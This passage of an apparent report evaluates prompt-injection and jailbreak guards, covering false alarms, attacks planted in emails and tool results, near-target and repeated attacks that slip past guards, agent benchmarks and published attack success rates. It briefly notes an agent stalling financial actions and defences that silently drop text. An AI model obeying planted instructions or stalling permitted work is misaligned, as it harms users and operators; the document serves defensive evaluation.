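- **Hard harmless prompts:** 1,472 prompts that discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour without attacking anything.
- **Disguised attacks:** 405 attacks with altered characters or spelling.
- **Distribution shift:** 2,000 prompts on specialised subjects and 1,998 in unusual formats.

Shire and Kim selected 872 of the hard harmless prompts by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 for the test. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 200 and disagreed about only one prompt, so mislabelled attacks cannot explain the high error rates.

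Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors themselves. One is a simple statistical model that counts words and word pairs, and the other two are small neural networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have broader purposes. The results in the table use a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's default.

| Detector | F1, ordinary inputs | FPR, external prompts | FPR, curated prompts | Recall, disguised attacks | FPR, unusual formats |
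|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46% | 33% | 97% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% | 99% | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% | 99% | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8% | 41% | 91% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% | 97% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 24% | 10% | 48% | 22% |

DeBERTa had the highest F1 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless inputs, but it flagged almost a third of the external security prompts. A buyer who saw only the first column would miss this. The F1 scores also favour the three detectors trained on the same sources, so the scores do not show that the other four are worse products.

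If 2% of the retailer's harmless messages resemble the external prompts and the rest resemble ordinary inputs, DeBERTa's rates would produce about 18,400 false alarms a day, an overall FPR of 1.8%. A third of those false alarms would fall on the 2% of messages about security. These results depend heavily on the assumed 2%, which the retailer would have to estimate from its own inbox.

Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. Shire and Kim swept the thresholds from 0 to 1 for the three detectors they had trained and found none, in any training run, that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 together with an FPR of at most 10% on the external prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word counts and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of the hard harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher, so a modest increase in the threshold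 would still leave most of them flagged. Better calibration did not help either, because it left the order of the scores unchanged.

This finding depends on the F1 target and on which detectors were searched. An F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90%, even with no false alarms. A retailer that would accept 80% recall in exchange for fewer blocked customers might still find a usable threshold. The search also covered only the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. ProtectAI met the 10% limit on external prompts at its default setting, although its F1 was too low.

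Changing the subject matter caused different failures. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 43.5% of attacks in the code set. It also flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts, although that rate varied widely between training runs. The word-count model caught 92% of the attacks in code and flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts. DistilBERT's overall F1 for the four subjects was 0.889, which does not show the missed attacks that would concern a software company or the blocked documents that would concern a law firm.

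For the format test, Shire and Kim repackaged hard harmless prompts. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them when they were formatted as JSON, which software often uses to return data, 80% when other text surrounded them, and 92% when they began with an official-looking prefix. Its FPR on the whole hard harmless set in the original format was 38%. The retailer's order-lookup tool might well return JSON, so a guard that inspects tool results needs to be tested on those results as well as on chat messages. Ordinary order data would presumably cause fewer false alarms than these security prompts did.

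The detectors had high recall on disguised attacks, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the result does not show how well they would detect unfamiliar ones.

### Training on harmless lookalikes

Training a guard on more harmless examples that resemble attacks can sharply reduce false positives on similar prompts but have little effect on prompts from other sources. Shire and Kim added 419 curated examples to the training data and retrained their two neural detectors. DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the curated test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the external prompts. DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the curated prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the external ones, though the drop on the external prompts could be chance variation between training runs.

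Shire and Kim attribute this to the detectors' reliance on words and sentence forms that are common in attacks but also appear in legitimate requests. The new examples were much more like the curated test prompts than the external ones, so the detectors probably learned to make an exception for that style of writing rather than to distinguish discussing an attack from carrying one out.

The word-count model offers some direct support for this explanation, because its weights are easy to read. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" pushed its score towards "attack", and such instruction-override terms appeared in 23% of the harmless external prompts. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists attack scored 0.850. Researchers cannot read the neural detectors' weights this way, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for those detectors.

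The form of a sentence also had an effect. DeBERTa flagged 59% of external prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as asking the model to play a role, and 25% of the others. Source mattered too, with an FPR of 37% on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 5% on prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. Shire and Kim found that form and source each had an effect after controlling for the other, and that form had the stronger effect.

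The FPR on external prompts showed no clear trend as the number of curated examples rose from 100 to 419. But 419 examples are only about 1.5% of the training data, and Shire and Kim did not try examples from the same public sources as the external prompts. The retailer should therefore collect lookalikes from its own inbox instead of asking a security engineer to invent them, and set some aside for testing.

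### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin covered a wider range of unfamiliar sources by leaving whole datasets out of training and testing on them. The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. On one dataset of injections and harmless prompts, a detector that used Llama 3.1 8B's activations was 94.5% accurate with related training data and 69.1% accurate without it. On the safe-guard set, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

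The underlying model could make an even larger difference. With the same method, the detector caught 98.9% of attacks hidden in tool responses when it used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, but none with those from Qwen 3.5 2B. A company that changes its main model would have to fully retest this kind of guard.

Fomin also left all datasets of one kind out of the training data at once. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy on indirect injections hardly changed (62.3% to 61.6%), although it improved on one email dataset and got worse on others. Training on other indirect attacks evidently did not guarantee catching a new collection of them.

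For comparison, Fomin ran two released guards as published and a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B. Only Fomin's own detector went through the leave-out procedure.

| Detector | Recall, indirect injections | Recall, attacks through tools | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | not tested | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | not tested | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 7.1% | 21.5% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's detector, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 91.5% | 3.7% |

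The 7.1% comes from a general-purpose model used as a judge with one basic set of instructions, and the same model did far better on indirect injections with other instructions. Quoting the first three rows as "7% to 37% for widely used guards" would therefore be misleading. The two released guards have no figure for attacks through tools because they cannot take an agent's tool descriptions as input. For a retailer whose assistant issues refunds, this gap may be a bigger problem than the low recall.

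### Attacks with near-zero scores

If a guard's missed attacks scored just under the threshold, a company could send borderline cases to a person or a better guard. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested whether this would work for ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset data, then kept it fixed for every other test. The indirect attacks were instructions planted in emails and tables from BIPIA. Some inserted scams or misinformation, while others hijacked the task, for example by making the model answer in another language.

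| Result | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Direct injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Planted scams and misinformation missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Planted hijacks missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| NotInject prompts flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% |

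The thresholds are so low that every missed attack in the table scored close to zero. The larger Prompt Guard 2, for instance, scored 69% of the planted hijacks below 0.004. If the retailer sent its staff the messages that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, the staff would never see these attacks. At the common default threshold of 0.5, the guards would miss at least as many attacks.

Biswas also computes 1 minus the score for each missed attack, calls the average "severity" and finds values between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout. This is weaker evidence than the miss rates, because any attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 necessarily has a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was well below each threshold.

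No threshold worked well for indirect attacks. ProtectAI tended to score the harmless documents higher than the documents with planted attacks, giving an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.44. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag only 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI missed at least 98% of the planted attacks. With its threshold set the same way, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96% of the hijacks and 68% of the scams and misinformation.

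In a smaller experiment that helps explain the misses, Biswas gave the guards the same mildly worded instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI's average score fell from 0.523 for the instructions alone to 0.070 inside a document, and a further test ruled out the extra length as the cause. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero in both cases. These guards seem to respond mainly to suspicious content, so they can miss a planted instruction that looks innocent.

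A judge based on Qwen2.5 7B also missed 81% of the hijacks at its fixed threshold, but its AUROC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. The retailer could probably catch more attacks with this judge by lowering the threshold, but doing the same with ProtectAI would not solve its problem.

To find out whether the missed attacks were dangerous, Biswas ran all 210 planted instructions on two live models, Qwen2.5 7B and 3B. Each model had to summarise the document and had no other defence. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model. On the 7B model, blocking everything the guard flagged would have reduced the ASR to 26% with ProtectAI, 25% with the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 40% with the smaller one.

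Attacks missed by ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 succeeded about as often as those they caught. Biswas concludes that the guards offered no selective protection against the attacks that worked. That seems right, but cutting successful attacks by more than a third is still useful. False alarms would be a serious drawback, because at the same thresholds these two guards flagged 40% and 15% of harmless documents.

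The target models were small and had no instructions to resist injection, so the success rates probably don't apply to a current commercial model. The planted attacks came from one benchmark, and the median input was 19 tokens long, about the length of a sentence. The retailer would need to repeat the test with full-length emails.

### Languages and groups of users

Translation is a good stress test because it can change a message's language while keeping its meaning. The clearest results on false positives come from a related task, phishing email detection. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on 170 legitimate emails in English and in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi translations.

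| Model | FPR, English | Average FPR, translations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was by far the best of the three models in English, but it lost that entire advantage on translated emails. In Bangla, it flagged 30.6% of the legitimate emails. Clumsy translation could explain some of the increase, since odd phrasing is a sign of phishing, and these models are no longer current. Still, the size of the change is a good reason not to assume that an English FPR holds for customers who use other languages.

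Guards can also miss more unsafe prompts in languages other than English. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool on 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. It found that existing guards were less effective outside English, except for the smallest Llama Guard, which stopped only 45% in either case. Similar error rates across languages therefore don't show that a guard works well. In Fomin's tests, the detector caught 55.8% of a multilingual set of jailbreaks that it had not trained on, the second-lowest recall among the six attack-only datasets. The attacks in that set differed in more than language, so language may not be the cause of the low recall.

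A main model's own refusals may hold up better. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that two models' safeguards in other languages performed within about 10% to 15% of their English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, especially outside English. These figures measure the models' answers, so a separate guard still needs its own test.

*Exstill* (2026) describes a test in six languages in which the developers' guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while three competitors flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. The developers made this comparison themselves, and these totals do not show the rate in any one language.

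People who share a language also write it differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews 2019 work by Sap and colleagues that found toxicity classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Those classifiers are old and were built to detect abuse, but a guard that relies on surface wording could plausibly make a similar mistake.

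Comparisons between groups can mislead when the test items also differ. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Among sentences that differed only in the group they named, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the original gap came from items containing reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Gaps in missed hate speech largely remained when the sentences were matched in the same way.

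*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) translated English prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with two translation systems, left the translations uncorrected and focused on recall at an FPR of 1% or less. The retailer could adapt this design for its injection guard. Uncorrected translations are realistic for attacks, since attackers may use the same tools. For harmless messages, the retailer should have fluent speakers check the wording, or it may measure the guard's reaction to bad translation. About 800 harmless messages per language would usually be enough to detect a rise in the FPR from 1% to 3%.

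## Tests of the whole application

The tests described so far score the guard's verdicts, but the assistant's subsequent actions affect the retailer's customers. The main model may resist an attack that the guard missed. The guard may also catch mostly attacks that the model would have refused anyway, in which case high recall hardly changes the number of fraudulent refunds. Biswas tested this on a small scale by running planted instructions on two live models. A full test runs the assistant with its model, tools and guard and counts the attacks that succeed.

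### The marginal effect of a guard

A guard's marginal effect is the ASR without it minus the ASR with it. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to the retailer's assistant with no guard, and 100 succeed. The tester then repeats the attacks with each of two guards.

| | Recall | Caught, of the 100 that would succeed | Caught, of the 900 that would fail | ASR with the guard | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
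| Guard A | 90% | 20 | 880 | 8% | 2 points |
| Guard B | 40% | 80 | 320 | 2% | 8 points |

Guard A has more than twice the recall of Guard B but prevents only a quarter as many successful attacks. Multiplying the unguarded ASR by a guard's miss rate gives the guarded ASR only if the guard catches the same share of the attacks that would succeed as of those that would fail. Here, that calculation predicts an ASR of 1% with Guard A and 6% with Guard B.

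Using the same attacks in every condition also makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for Guard A's marginal effect is about 2 ± 0.9 points. With a fresh set of 1,000 attacks for each condition, it would be about 2 ± 2.5 points, which is too wide to rule out that the guard has no effect. Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the tester should run each attack more than once.

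Adding a guardrail can make attacks succeed more often. Wang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in the user's message before the main model reads it. With this defence, the attack success rate for one family of multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B rose from 22.7% to 89.3%, perhaps because the garbled text was less likely to trigger the model's refusals.

### Separate scores for each layer

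*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of jailbreaks that pass each guard and the share that succeed. The main model was again Llama 3 8B, and the figures are averages over six families of attack.

| Guard | Attacks that pass the guard | ASR | Marginal effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | – |
| Llama Guard, on inputs | 70.1% | 9.2% | 0.8 |
| WildGuard, on inputs | 39.0% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
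| Prompt Guard | 40.7% | 2.7% | 7.2 |
| Token Highlighter | 7.6% | 3.3% | 6.6 |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 0.1% | 9.9 |

Llama Guard caught 30% of the attacks but reduced the ASR by less than one percentage point. In one family it caught 62% of the attacks, but the ASR fell only from 13% to 10% because most of the attacks it caught would have failed anyway. SelfGrader, the researchers' own guard, did best in this table and had an FPR of 1.9%. QGuard, which I leave out of the table, stopped every attack but also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.

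 Zhang and colleagues exclude it from their comparison of practical guards for that reason.

Prompt Guard and WildGuard let through almost the same share of attacks, yet Prompt Guard's marginal effect is about twice as large. Most of the difference comes from one family of multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 22.7% of the time without a guard. Zhang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard stopped all of these attacks and WildGuard almost none. But when Wang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard on the same family with the same main model, it let through 99.5% of the attacks. The two teams' figures for Prompt Guard agree on the other five families. With Wang and colleagues' result for the disputed family, Prompt Guard's average ASR would be about 6.5%, slightly worse than WildGuard's. The results may differ because the teams passed the conversations to the guard in different ways.

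The share of attacks that pass a guard is even harder to compare across papers when the guard checks outputs. Zhang and colleagues report that 96.6% of one set of handwritten jailbreaks passed Llama Guard, while Wang and colleagues report 6.1% for the same set, although both give an ASR of 6.1%. Zhang and colleagues appear to count every answer that the guard allowed, including the main model's refusals, while Wang and colleagues count only harmful answers. A guard should allow refusals, so the 96.6% does not show that Llama Guard failed.

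Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, avoided this problem by testing the output check only where it had something to catch. Their guard uses one language-model agent to check the user's message and another to check the main model's answer. On all the jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, the input check caught 93.1%, and the two checks together caught 93.9%. The output check looks almost useless in these figures, but many of the jailbreaks never produced a harmful answer. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only those that had produced one, using three measures:

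- The input miss rate is the share of these jailbreaks that the input check missed.
- The output detection rate is the share of the missed jailbreaks that the output check then caught.
- Overall detection is the share that either check caught, which equals 1 − input miss rate × (1 − output detection rate).

| Guard | Input miss rate | Output detection rate | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
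| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Every jailbreak in this subset succeeds without a guard, so the guard's overall detection rate on the subset is also its marginal effect there. GuardrailAgent's input check missed 6.9% of all the jailbreaks but 13.7% of the successful ones. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 60.5% of all the jailbreaks and 56.2% of the successful ones. Because the two miss rates changed in opposite directions, a retailer can't use a standard correction to work out from a published recall figure how many dangerous attacks a guard would miss.

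GuardrailAgent's output check raised overall detection only from 86.3% to 88.5%. AutoDefense, a guard that checks only outputs, caught 47.3% of the same subset. These figures don't allow a direct comparison of the two output checks, because AutoDefense also received the easier attacks that GuardrailAgent's input check had already stopped. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose main models with weak safety training, so a guard would probably prevent fewer successful attacks on a current model, which refuses more by itself.

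### Agents that have a job to do

For an agent, a test also has to show whether the guard lets it finish its work. Most current tests of this kind descend from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat system Slack. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in something the agent reads. It produces three scores:

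- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one.
- ASR is the share of cases in which it completes the attacker's task.

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same case. The retailer's assistant might refund the right customer and also send somebody's order history to a stranger. That case would count towards both utility under attack and the ASR. AgentDojo's software determines success from the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment, such as whether money has left an account (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026). *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard by placing it just before each tool call runs and measuring both ASR and utility.

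A guard that blocked every tool call would have an ASR of zero, and so would an agent that never did anything. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a milder case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default system prompt, but transcripts showed that it often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. The researchers switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act. This problem is easy to miss with benchmarks such as WASP, which tests browsing agents and records only whether an attack succeeds. *Heads of Security* (2026) therefore had to add its own measure of utility under attack.

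*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defences on AgentDojo. With no defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 43% to 88% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, depending on the kind of task. PIGuard reduced this attack's success rate to zero on both models, a drop of 0.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least 43 points for GPT-4o-mini.

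PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced utility by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. For a company using Claude Haiku 4.5, that loss would far outweigh the 0.3-point improvement. The ASR of zero also applies only to the standard attack. When the attacker could adapt, the ASR with PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was 28%. Restricting an agent's actions can reduce utility just as much. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request, lowered utility on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which sets rules for tool calls, lowered utility by at most 7 points.

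The 88% was for tasks in which the agent's actions depended on a document, for example when the user asked it to do everything on a to-do list. On other tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the unguarded ASR was at most 64%. An assistant that works through a support inbox by itself resembles the riskier case, since its actions depend on the emails. If the retailer tested the assistant only with precise requests from the chat window, it would probably underestimate the ASR.

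AgentDojo's original attacks rarely succeed against current models. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. It compared the benchmarks' own attacks with "near-target" attacks, which aim for a result close to the correct one. For instance, a near-target attack might make the retailer's assistant give a customer the wrong deadline for returns, rather than email a stranger. The table covers near-target attacks that aim to introduce an error, and shows the share of test positions at which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

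| Main model | AgentDojo, original | AgentDojo, near-target | AgentDyn, original | AgentDyn, near-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 1.0% | 43.4% |
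| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 32.0% |

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A near-target attack aimed at a tool counts as successful as soon as the agent calls that tool with the requested key details, whereas the original attacks must pass the benchmark's check. But Gong and colleagues found a similar gap when the models answered questions about documents, where a judge model scored both types of attack.

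These tests ran without a separate guard, so the figures give only the baseline for measuring a guard's marginal effect. On AgentDojo's original attacks, a guard could lower Claude Opus 5's ASR by at most 1.5 points, because its ASR without one is already that low. Near-target attacks leave more room to improve, but they may be harder for a guard to detect because the result the attacker wants looks like ordinary work.

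AgentDyn is also harder for defences. Its tasks include helpful third-party instructions that an agent must follow to finish the job. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all the defences that scored near-perfectly on earlier benchmarks performed poorly on it. A guard that treats every instruction in a document as an attack would do well on a benchmark without such instructions but badly in a support inbox, where most emails ask for something.

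### Attacks ignored and text lost

Suppose the retailer uses a model to translate product reviews, and one review tells the reader to ignore the others and call the product terrible. The model fails if it obeys. It should translate the sentence, and silently leaving it out damages the translation. The ASR is zero whether the model translates the sentence or omits it.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built SecFid, a benchmark of 1,168 examples. Each example plants an instruction in a document so that the output shows whether the model obeyed the instruction, processed it as data or ignored it. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a text that contains a planted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys answers "California", one that processes the question as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores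 the question leaves Stanford out. The other tasks are counting, translation and editing.

Security is the share of outputs in which the model did not obey the planted instruction, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore the text. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations, including four published defences that change the main model or its input format, and no configuration scored well on both measures.

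| Configuration | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look equally good on security, but they change the model's behaviour differently. Of the attacks that worked on the undefended 8B model, the model processed 54% correctly and ignored 37% with SecAlign. With DefensiveTokens, it processed 27% correctly and ignored 60%. Those newly ignored attacks account for at most 30 points of the 46-point rise in ignored text under DefensiveTokens. In at least 16% of all examples, therefore, the defence made the model ignore text that it had not been obeying before.

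The fidelity score overstates how well undefended models perform, because an output that obeys the attack usually doesn't count as ignoring the text. Llama 3.3 70B had a fidelity of 96.5% but processed the planted text as data in only 57.1% of cases. With SecAlign, its fidelity fell to 71.0%, but the share of cases in which it processed the text as data rose to 70.1%. SecAlign therefore improved the model as measured by how often the translation or list contains what it should.

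Hermon and colleagues found the same problem in 252 scenarios with tool-using agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all had perfect security and would have scored the same on ASR alone, but their fidelity was 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively.

SecFid did not test separate guards of the kind the retailer would buy, but a guard that deletes suspicious sentences has the same weakness. The utility lost with PIGuard and ProtectAI shows that this weakness matters in practice. The right balance depends on the job. The project page, *SecFid* (2026), contrasts a translation service, which should keep a suspicious sentence, with a payments agent, which should drop it. SecFid's rule for when to drop text has the same form as the threshold calculation for false alarms, with the harm from losing the text in place of the harm from a false alarm.

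Developers can reduce the conflict. When the researchers retrained SecAlign's 8B model to favor processing text over ignoring it, fidelity on an editing task absent from the training data rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security rose slightly, from 98.9% to 99.3%. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers tested only one model against fixed attacks.

### Rates that laboratories publish

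AI companies now publish ASRs for agents that browse the web or operate a computer. In late 2025, Anthropic released a chart for Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, with three results for each of four models: the model alone, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. This is a good format because readers can see how much the safeguards change the ASR. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic calculated the ASR as a share of all the attacks. A rate of 1% could therefore mean one success in every environment or many successes in a few.

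The February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards lowered it by 21.5 percentage points. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. A company that relied on the coding result to approve a computer-use agent would greatly underestimate the risk.

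Later models did better. Anthropic's June 2026 safety report (system card) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has separate tests for coding, computer use and browser use, along with a live bug bounty. Claude Opus 5 then improved further on all three uses. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against its browser agent in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, that result supports an ASR below about 2.3% for similar scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the ASR after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

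In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect prompt injections succeeded far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an ASR of about 0.05% for direct attacks on the Sol version and 3.77% for indirect ones. According to the article, these rates are not the probability of a breach in real use.

PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach* from long office tasks and attacks based on its own threat research. The company sells AI security services, so it has an interest in high attack success rates (ASRs), unlike a laboratory, which has an interest in low ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest ASR, 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. Grok 4.5 had the highest, 91.4%.

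Two models appear in enough of these tests to show how far the results depend on the choice of test.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original attacks | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentDojo, near-target attacks | 7.5% | 32.4% |
| The maker's own tests | 0% (browser) | 3.77% (indirect) |
| FrontierBreach | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Each figure applies to one model with one set of tools, tested against one set of attacks with a given number of attempts. None is the ASR of the retailer's assistant, which has a refund tool and an inbox that no laboratory has tested. The published rates can help the retailer choose a main model, since Opus 5 had the lower ASR in all four rows, although the makers' own tests are not directly comparable. To measure what a guard adds, the retailer has to test its own assistant with the guard on and off, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model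 or adds a tool.

### Delay, memory and cost

A guard also has to run on every request without adding too much delay or using too much memory. Wang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and SelfDefend added almost no delay, and that most other guards added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest and used the most memory. The version that checks inputs also had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5%, compared with 23.7% for the model without a guard.

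Delay depends on the traffic used to measure it. Some input guards had a negative delay on attacks, because a blocked request never reaches the main model. The retailer would hardly notice this saving, since 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless. Delay also depends on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues measured 10.3 seconds for Prompt Guard, but its delay was negligible in Wang and colleagues' test. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds, and it needed only 640 MB of extra memory because it uses the main model as the guard. However, it also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, which a company renting its model may not receive.

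Wang and colleagues combined security, efficiency and utility in one ranking. They rescaled delay, memory, FPR, ASR and the share of attacks that passed the guard to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the five. Prompt Guard came first, although 60% of attacks passed it. The input version of GuardReasoner came last despite its low ASR, below even a filter that left the ASR essentially unchanged. Equal weights make delay and memory two fifths of the score, which few companies protecting a refund tool would choose. The retailer would do better to set limits for delay and FPR, then pick the guard within those limits that has the largest marginal effect.

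Small delays add up for agents because a guardrail may run many times in one task. OpenAI's injection guard, for example, runs before each tool call and again on the result. The first version of its documentation page lists how long one check takes with different judge models.

| Judge model | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.2 s | 2.5 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
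| gpt-4.1 | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| gpt-5 | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 5.9 s | 9.0 s |
| gpt-5-nano | 5.9 s | 10.1 s |

If the retailer's assistant looks up an order, issues a refund and sends a reply, the guard runs six times. These checks add about 9 seconds with the default model and about 35 with gpt-5-nano. If the delays are independent, about one in four such requests will include at least one check slower than the 95th percentile. The quickest judge, gpt-4.1-nano, caught nothing at a 1% FPR.

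GuardrailAgent takes 6.8 seconds to check an input and 3.6 seconds to check an output, and costs about $0.009 for a request that goes through both checks. Nearly all of the retailer's requests are harmless and would go through both, so the bill would be about $9,000 a day. Dividing the cost per request by the base rate and the marginal effect gives the cost of each successful attack prevented. With a base rate of one in 1,000, that is about $110 if the marginal effect is 8 points and $450 if it is 2 points. False alarms would cost more than the model calls. At GuardrailAgent's FPR of 1.6%, there would be about 16,000 false alarms a day, which would cost £32,000 at the £2 each assumed earlier.

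## Red-teaming and the time needed to get past a guard

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from attacks written before the test began. But someone who wants a fraudulent refund from the retailer can keep changing a blocked message until a version gets through. Red-teamers imitate this and report the effort it took, which is the time-to-bypass that NIST's Playbook suggests under MEASURE 2.7.

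### Repeated attempts

Suppose the retailer's guard misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets past the guard is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. On these assumptions, a guard with a lower miss rate takes more attempts to get past on average, but an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

| Recall | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
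|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

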